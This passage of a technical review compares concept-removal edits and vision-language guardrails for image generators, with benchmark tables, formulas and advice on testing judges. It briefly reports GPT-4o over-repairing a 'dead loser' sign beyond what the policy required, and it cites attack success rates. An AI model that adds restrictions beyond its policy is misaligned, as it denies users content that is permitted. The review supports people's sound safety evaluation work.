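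The developers trained the transcoder using only text prompts, without generating any images. They ran the prompts through the text encoder, passed the results to the original layer, and trained the transcoder to reproduce that layer's outputs. They used 17,600 prompts for the main layer and 330,000 for the second network. They also replaced the usual sparsity penalty with TopK, which separates active features from inactive ones more cleanly, and added terms that keep more features in use. On Infinity-2B, the added terms raised the average of the removal and retention scores from 58.0% to 72.2%.

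BLOCK needs only the concept's name to choose which features to edit. It takes every feature that the name's tokens activate and rewrites that feature's column in $W_{dec}$, so that the name produces what an empty token would. Suppose the name activates feature 3 at strength 2, and the empty token activates feature 7 at strength 0.5. BLOCK replaces column 3 with a quarter of column 7. At strength 2, the new column contributes half of column 7, as the empty token would.

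Unlike SAeUron, the rule makes no comparison with other prompts. If feature 3 is also active for a harmless word, the rule removes the feature's contribution to that word too. The selection also depends on the concept's name, so different words for the same thing may activate other features that the rule does not remove.

The BLOCK tests covered 10 styles and 20 objects, and a vision-language model judged the pictures. The paper reports removal as the share of pictures in which the judge doesn't recognise the target. This can be misleading, because the judge recognised the intended style in only 31.8% of FLUX.1's unedited pictures, so an edit that did nothing would score 68.2% for style removal. The table therefore shows how often the judge still recognised the target. LOCOEDIT is a formula-based edit limited to the layers that matter most for the concept.

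| Generator | Target | Unedited | LOCOEDIT | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Styles | 62.1% | 58.5% | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| FLUX.1 | Styles | 31.8% | 33.6% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
| Infinity-2B | Styles | 38.8% | 18.7% | 31.4% | 13.2% |
| Infinity-8B | Styles | 63.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 14.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Objects | 94.3% | 62.1% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| FLUX.1 | Objects | 95.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
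| Infinity-2B | Objects | 95.6% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Infinity-8B | Objects | 96.4% | 11.3% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

BLOCK removed the most in every case except objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where UCE left half as many as BLOCK. But UCE also cut recognition of other objects there to 82.2%, compared with 93.0% for BLOCK. BLOCK's worst side effect was on Infinity-2B, where removing one object lowered recognition of the others from 95.6% to 84.5%.

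The same team also ran SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The judge still recognised 33.5% of styles and 35.6% of objects, so BLOCK outperformed the older method by only three or four percentage points.

### Sequential requests

Successive edits to the same weights can accumulate damage, but BLOCK largely avoids this because each removal rewrites its own set of columns. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, removing ten concepts one by one gives the same result as removing them together. The two results should match exactly only when the concepts share no features, since a column can hold only one replacement.

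The team removed up to ten styles or objects and combined removal and retention into a single score. After removing ten objects one at a time, BLOCK still scored above 70% on every generator. LOCOEDIT fell by more than 30 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B, and both LOCOEDIT and UCE lost roughly 15 to 20 points on FLUX.1. The two older methods did better when they removed all the concepts in one edit, but BLOCK stayed ahead, and its lead grew with the number of concepts.

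Separate features also make it easier to lift a ban. With SAeUron, an operator removes the concept's features from the list. With BLOCK, a team that has kept the original columns can restore them, except any that another ban also uses.

### Tests on nudity

To remove nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained a new SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 ordinary captions from MS-COCO. They added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that the SAE could learn features for nudity, then used the same two prompts to select those features. The number of exposed body parts in pictures from the I2P prompts fell from 743 to 18, compared with 28 for AdvUnlearn and 111 for MACE. FID rose only slightly, from 14.04 for the unedited model to 14.37.

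The counts for individual body parts suggest that the edit was not very selective. Counts of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 362 to 8, or 97.8%. Counts of armpits, bellies and feet, which most policies allow, fell from 381 to 10, or 97.4%. Dressing a nude person would also hide many of these parts, so the counts don't show whether the edit kept the person in the image.

BLOCK's results for nudity are weaker, though it was tested on newer generators. On FLUX.1, it reduced nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 605 to 153, compared with 173 for UCE and 199 for EraseAnything, a method designed for this type of model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the success rate of P4D attacks from 67.3% to 35.6%. BLOCK selects features by name, which probably puts it at a disadvantage on the I2P prompts that never mention nudity.

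Neither paper reports separate removal scores for gore, self-harm or horror. *PEAK* (2026) uses SAE features to make a lasting edit. It reports effective removal of unsafe concepts, objects and styles on more than one architecture.

### What the shared stage saves

Training the SAE for objects took 27 hours and 40 minutes on one graphics card, and training the SAE for styles took 59 hours. At the speed Gong and colleagues measured on a similar card, ESD could make about 27 separate edits in the time it took to train the object SAE. SAeUron therefore saves computing time only for a team that expects to remove many concepts.

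BLOCK's shared stage is much shorter, at about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 90 for FLUX.1 and 11 to 13 for the Infinity models. Each removal then takes about a second or less, but a new generator needs a new transcoder. UCE needs at most five seconds of preparation and half a second per concept, so BLOCK always takes more computing time in total. BLOCK also adds about half a second to every picture from the two diffusion models. Its advantage over UCE is better results, especially after many removals.

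The remaining work for each category is mostly human judgement. Cywiński and Deja used the same settings for every style, but for objects they tuned both the number of features and the strength $\gamma$, whose best values ranged from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. Finding such values requires test pictures and a way to tell whether they show the concept. UnlearnCanvas provides such a check only for its own styles and objects.

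Strong settings can also distort the picture. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAE features can detect a concept well but control it poorly, because changing them directly can cause such distortion by producing activations unlike any the generator normally handles.

Features make it easier to check an edit in advance, because a developer can see where a feature is active in sample pictures before disabling it. Cywiński and Deja also had GPT-4o describe selected features from such pictures, and it identified rabbits' ears and faces, for example. If a feature selected for "violence" responded to crowds, a reviewer could remove it from the list before it affected customers' pictures.

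### Concepts that are spread out or missing

Dogs suit this approach because they have recognisable parts, and the features SAeUron selected for them often stood for ears or paws. Violence may not have such a small set of features. It could involve features for blood, blades, raised arms and frightened faces, and disabling them all would also damage permitted pictures. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron struggles with abstract concepts that have no distinct look, and with removing a concept while keeping similar ones.

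Two later methods try to represent each concept with fewer or more distinct features, but they use labels in the shared training stage. *SAEmnesia* (2025) labels the concepts during SAE training and assigns each one to a single feature. Compared with the previous best SAE method, it cuts the search for settings by 96.67%, equivalent to trying one setting instead of 30, and improves accuracy by 28.4% when removing nine objects in sequence. SAEParate, the method of *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), keeps each concept spread over several features but uses concept identities in training to separate the concepts from one another. Both methods require choosing the concepts before training.

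Both teams tested how their methods handle concepts missing from the training data by training on half the styles. SAeUron removed 99.8% of the styles it had trained on but only 51.0% of the others. BLOCK, on Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored 71.2% on the styles it had trained on and 52.6% on the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 38% on that generator, so BLOCK's effect on unfamiliar styles was small.

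In SAeUron, a concept missing from the SAE's features can also bypass them. To protect picture quality, the method adds back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is 18% to 20% of the variation in the activations. Anything in that remainder reaches the picture unchanged. BLOCK has no such bypass because its transcoder replaces the layer, but the transcoder's errors therefore also affect ordinary prompts.

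A developer can reduce the problem by including prompts for many kinds of harm in the shared stage, even kinds that the current policy allows. BLOCK has an advantage here because its training uses only encoded text, so the prompts could describe content that would be illegal to generate. The legal limits on testing still apply.

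## Can a written policy replace labelled examples?

On present evidence, a written policy can only partly replace labelled examples. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can apply a new rule to a picture without further training, so a team doesn't need thousands of labelled pictures to get a first verdict. But when researchers gave such models five different policies for the same pictures, many verdicts didn't match the policy. Somebody still has to label a small sample to check whether the model applies the rule as intended. A verdict also doesn't change the generator, so a separate step is needed to act on it.

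### How a model applies a rule to a picture

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes them together with the prompt. To use the model as a judge, an operator puts the policy in the prompt and asks whether the picture is safe. The operator can change the policy by editing that text.

However, the text has to specify how to treat borderline cases. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to write policies that include described examples alongside the rules. One policy forbids promoting hate groups but allows a historical Nazi flag in a museum exhibit and a swastika in a Hindu context. These descriptions serve some of the same purpose as labelled pictures, and someone has to think of them or check the ones a model writes.

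Some guardrails built on such models are less flexible. According to Piao and colleagues, an operator can exempt one of LlavaGuard's nine categories or adjust that category's rules, but can't add a tenth. By contrast, SafeWatch, a guardrail for video, accepts policies in ordinary language.

When the judge finds a picture unsafe, the system can refuse the request, repair the picture or try again with different random noise. Retrying is simple, but it gives the judge more chances to miss something. Suppose a judge misses one unsafe picture in five and never flags a safe one, and the system retries until a picture passes. If 30% of the pictures for a prompt are unsafe, about 8% of those that pass will be unsafe. For the P4D attack prompts, which led Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce nudity 98.7% of the time, the figure would be about 94%. Retrying is therefore better suited to accidental violations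 than to attack prompts, which call for a refusal or a repair.

### SafeEditor: repairing the finished picture

SafeEditor, the repair model from the tobacco example, learned its policy from GPT-4o's annotations. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made a picture for each prompt, and GPT-4o either accepted the picture or slightly rewrote the prompt so that Stable Diffusion could make another. This continued for up to four rounds. Zhang and colleagues then trained Nexus-Gen, a model that can both analyse and generate pictures, to reproduce the reasoning and the edits.

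The rules cover six kinds of harm, and the seventh category in the data is safe prompts. Of the 21,753 examples from prompts labelled unsafe, 12,595 (58%) have only one round, which appears to mean that GPT-4o accepted the first picture without repair.

A repair can go further than the policy requires. In one example, the prompt was for a person with a "dead loser" sign, which GPT-4o classed as harassment. It changed the prompt so that it specified a positive message. The next picture had gibberish on the sign, which broke no rule, but GPT-4o rejected it for not being positive. The final sign read "Spread Love and Kindness".

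The trained model takes only a prompt and a picture as input, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on a new policy. One of the model's rules bans nudity "regardless of realism or artistic intent", so a museum that wanted to allow classical nudes would probably have to retrain it.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeEditor raised the share of images GPT-4o classified as safe from 85.3% to 94.4%, while the prompt-matching score fell only from 33.57 to 32.55. PromptGuard, which modifies the prompt, reached 96.9% but cut the matching score to 25.06. GPT-4o also annotated SafeEditor's training data, so if it misread a rule, the error could affect both the repairs and the safety score without anyone noticing.

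### Concept Corrector: checking during generation

Concept Corrector needs no training of its own. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, pause Stable Diffusion 2.1 after 10 and 30 of its 50 denoising steps and estimate the finished picture:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\bar\beta_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\bar\beta_t$ are the proportions of picture and noise. If these proportions are 0.8 and 0.6, a latent value of 1.1 with predicted noise of 0.5 gives a clean estimate of $(1.1-0.3)/0.8=1$. The autoencoder turns the estimate into a preview, and an off-the-shelf vision-language model answers yes or no for each concept on a list.

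If the answer is yes, the remaining steps use a different cross-attention output:

$$(1-M)\,A(p)+M\,A'(p_n) ,$$

where $A(p)$ is the usual output for the user's prompt and $A'(p_n)$ is a modified version for a written replacement. After the first check, the mask $M$ selects the region that shows the concept. After the second, it covers the whole picture, because there is less time left to correct it.

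The two checks together removed more nudity than either did alone. The unedited model produced nudity for 61.5% of the test prompts. That fell to 40.0% with only the late check, 13.5% with only the early one, and 4.0% with both. The rate for Van Gogh's style fell from 99.5% to 2.0%, and the rate for birds from 89.5% to 3.5%.

Shock was much harder to remove, falling only from 95.0% to 37.0%, even though the team added elements such as blood, ugly faces and surprising faces to the list. The replacement for a surprising face was "Smiling face", so the method might also change harmless expressions, such as a guest's at a surprise party.

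The checks increased the time to generate a picture from 2.81 seconds to 8.48, of which the vision-language model took 4.96. With ready-made detectors the total was 4.26 seconds, and shock fell further, to 24.5%. But the same detectors also scored the final pictures, which favours them in this comparison.

Someone adds a category by writing its name and a replacement. The vision-language model could in principle answer questions about a full policy, but Meng and colleagues used only the names of concepts and their elements. A long policy would also need a suitable replacement for each kind of violation.

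### GuardPaint: a trained auditor

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, purpose-built judge, trained on 82,000 pairs of pictures and prompts that a vision-language model had labelled as safe, nudity or violence. During the last two denoising steps, the judge marks unsafe regions, and a separate model repaints them in five different ways.

Each candidate gets a score. Let $S$ be its safety, $S_0$ the safety of the unrepaired picture, and $B$ the auditor's confidence that the repair suppresses the unsafe content. If the candidate also passes minimum levels for picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt, its score is

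$$u=\max(S-S_0-0.01,\,0)\times B ,$$

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose $S_0=0.3$. A candidate with $S=0.9$ that no longer matches the prompt scores zero, while one with $S=0.7$ and $B=0.8$ that passes both tests scores 0.312 and wins. If all five score zero, generation continues with the unrepaired picture, so a service would need another check at the end to block it.

GuardPaint reduced the success rate of the SneakyPrompt attack from 7.00% to 1.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 8.25% to 6.99% on FLUX.1. The repainting model is based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may explain part of the difference. In a held-out test, the auditor found 78% of the pictures that the vision-language model had labelled as nude and 89% of those it had labelled as violent.

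Dhoot and colleagues say that covering harms such as stereotyping would require more detailed labels, new training data and possibly a separate output in the auditor. The repainting model also learned from safe and unsafe examples, so it would probably need retraining too. A team could have a vision-language model label the new pictures under a written policy, but the auditor would then be trained on any labelling mistakes.

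| System | Training data | Does it take a new policy as text? | What a new category needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEditor | 27,253 examples, annotated by GPT-4o under written rules | Not tested; the rules shaped the training data | New rules, new annotations and retraining |
| Concept Corrector | None of its own | No, names of concepts | A name and a written replacement |
| GuardPaint | 82,000 pictures with prompts, labelled by a model | No, only nudity and violence | New labelled pictures and retraining |

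### Five policies for the same pictures

Piao and colleagues introduced SafeEditBench in March 2026 to test whether a judge's verdicts change correctly when the policy changes. They argue that earlier evaluations mostly use one fixed standard, and they include SafeVision among these. SafeVision is a 2025 guardrail whose paper has "robust policy adherence" in its title.

The test starts with unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set, covering nine kinds of harm. An image editor, Google's Nano Banana, makes a second version of each picture in which only the offending part is different. A gun might become a camera, for example, while the rest of the scene stays the same. A judge therefore can't rely on the general look of the scene. Human annotators then label every picture as safe or unsafe under each of five policies:

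- L1 permits offensive, shocking and adult content but forbids things like credible threats against a particular person. None of the test pictures breaks it.
- L2 has no rule against sexual content but forbids gratuitous gore and the glorification of self-harm.
- L3 resembles the rules of a large platform. It bans explicit nudity but allows breastfeeding and classical statues.
- L4 protects "social morale". It bans displays of extreme wealth and health advice that the state hasn't approved.
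- L5 is a strict religious code that forbids kissing, tight clothing and images associated with gambling. According to the annotators, 59% of the pictures break it.

The unedited originals make up only half the pictures, so some of the edited "safe" versions must also break L5. Replacing a gun with a camera, for example, leaves everyone's clothing unchanged.

The benchmark uses F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$. L1 has no unsafe pictures, so F1 doesn't work there and the score is accuracy instead. The table gives the main results, and its first seven rows all use the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce the correct answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) lets it produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones.

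| Judge | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no extra training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised training on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised training on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| RL on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| SafeGuard-VL, RL only | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
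| SafeGuard-VL, RL with edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |

After supervised training on L1, the model called every picture safe, which is always correct under L1 but misses every violation under the other four policies. This is an extreme case because every training answer was presumably "safe". Supervised training on L5 did much less harm to results under the other policies. Scores fell by only 6.8 points on L1 and 1.4 on L2, though Piao and colleagues call these drops severe, and scores on L3 and L4 rose.

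Some of the higher scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that flagged every picture under L5 would get an F1 of 74.2 (recall 1, precision 0.59). Only one judge in the table did better, and it had supervised training on L5. GLM-4V-9B gave no correct verdicts under L1 but scored 73.4 under L5, so it probably flagged almost everything under both. The low scores under L2 may partly reflect how few pictures break that policy.

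### Did training help?

Piao and colleagues designed SafeGuard-VL to judge pictures by whatever policy it is given. The full version is trained in two stages. The model first learns to describe about 100,000 unsafe pictures from the internet, without judging them. The base model's captions tend to leave out the harmful details, so another model adds them. In the second stage, the model receives a picture and a policy, and reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the label. The method therefore still depends on labelled pictures.

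The SafeEditBench results are for versions of SafeGuard-VL that use only the second stage. The version trained on LlavaGuard's original data scored 45.6 overall, below the untrained base model's 48.7, while the version trained on edited pairs scored 49.4. The published overall scores don't equal the averages of the five policy scores, which are 50.4 for the edited-pairs version and 49.3 for the base model, but the edited-pairs version leads by about one point either way.

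The test set is too small for a one-point difference to mean much. The paper gives its size as both 128 images and 62 pairs (124 images), but the L1 scores all fit a total of 118. If 118 is right, each image is worth 0.85 points under L1, and the best version's advantage comes from eight images. Under L3 and L5, that version did worse than the base model. Edited pairs may well be better training data than unpaired images, but these results don't establish that SafeGuard-VL follows unfamiliar policies better than a model with no extra training.

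Labelled training helped much more when the policy was conventional. Piao and colleagues ran a larger test, UnsafeBench, with OpenAI's content policy in the prompt. The full version of SafeGuard-VL scored 72.2 and the base model scored 41.7. A specialised judge may therefore work well for a team whose policy resembles those of the large platforms, but a team with unusual rules has reason to try a general model too.

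Specialised training can make a judge unable to answer new questions. When asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene, QwenGuard-7B returned a safety assessment. It scored 12.1 on BLINK, a general test of visual understanding, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.7.

Most of the judges in this comparison have nine billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may follow written policies more closely, but a team would have to test that on its own policy.

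### What a better judge would change for concept editing

Even a perfect judge doesn't change what a generator can produce. SafeEditBench tests verdicts on existing pictures, so its scores don't measure how well any edit works. But concept editing can use a judge to decide when to steer a picture during generation, which generated pictures belong in a training set, and whether the finished edit has worked.

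The problem a misread policy causes depends on how the judge is used. Suppose the service bans tobacco except in historical scenes, but its judge ignores the exception. As a trigger for steering, the judge would cause cigarettes to be removed from pictures of wartime soldiers. As a labeller, it would put historical scenes among the examples to erase. If 50 of 200 training pictures were historical, a quarter of the examples would train the model to remove content the policy allows. As a checker, the judge would then count the removal of cigarettes from historical scenes as a success.

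Using a different model for the final check helps only if it makes different mistakes. Under L1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GLM-4V-9B and QwenGuard-7B all misjudged more than half the test pictures, none of which broke the policy. Two models with the same bias can agree on a wrong verdict, so the check needs some human labels.

### Checking a category that has no detector

Suppose a team has edited a generator to stop it from producing scenes of humiliation, for which there is no equivalent of NudeNet. The team can turn the policy into questions about visible facts:

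- Are other people mocking or degrading someone in the picture?
- Does that person look distressed?
- Is this clearly a performance, a sport or a game?

A picture breaks the policy if the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. Asking the questions separately lets the team see which part of the rule the judge gets wrong and reuse the stored answers if the rule changes.

Before using the judge, the team should test it on perhaps 200 pictures that the unedited model generated and people labelled under the policy. About half should be harmless near-misses, such as a comedian with a custard pie in the face, a wrestler pinned to the mat or a graduate drenched by her friends. A random set would overstate the judge's accuracy, because ordinary pictures such as landscapes are easy to classify.

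SafeEditBench suggests another simple test, in which the team gives the judge the same pictures with a policy that explicitly permits humiliation. If the judge still flags them, its verdicts depend on something other than the written policy.

For the main test, the team runs the unedited and edited models with the same prompts and random seeds. Reviewers then need to look at pictures that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the edited model makes 1,000 pictures and the judge flags 20, of which reviewers confirm 15. They also examine 200 of the other 980, chosen at random, and find 5 violations. The estimated total is

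$$15+\frac{5}{200}\times 980\approx 40 ,$$

or 4% of the pictures, twice the rate that the judge reported. The estimate is rough, because 5 violations in 200 is compatible with anything from about 8 to 56 among the 980.

The reviewers should label pictures from the edited model, not only from the original, because an edit can damage faces and bodies, and the judge may make mistakes on damaged pictures that it didn't make on undamaged ones. If the reviewers find no unsafe content in a random sample of $n$ pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level. With a sample of 300, that is about 1%, which may be acceptable for rude gestures but not for the most serious content.

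The team then reuses the near-misses as prompts. It asks the edited model for the comedian, the wrestler and the graduate, and reviewers check whether the pictures still show them. If the comedian has become a man calmly eating a pie, the judge will correctly classify the picture as safe, and only comparing it with the prompt will reveal the damage.

### Making test pairs

Edited pairs make a stricter test than separate pictures because the team can require a judge to classify both pictures in a pair correctly. A judge that flags everything gets half the pictures right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs right.

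An editor might make a pair for the humiliation policy by turning a jeering crowd into a cheering one and changing nothing else. People then have to label both versions, because the editor may have changed too little or added something else the policy forbids.

Piao and colleagues had planned to edit pictures both from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe, but Nano Banana doesn't allow users to create explicit harmful content, so every pair in SafeEditBench starts from an unsafe picture. SafetyPairs, another way to make test pairs with an image editor, also depends on unsafe source images. For humiliation, the unedited generator can probably produce them. For a new kind of harm, the team may have only a few source images, and the edited versions will cover only the situations those images show. For content that is illegal to possess, an unauthorised developer can't lawfully hold a source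 image and can prepare only the harmless near-misses.
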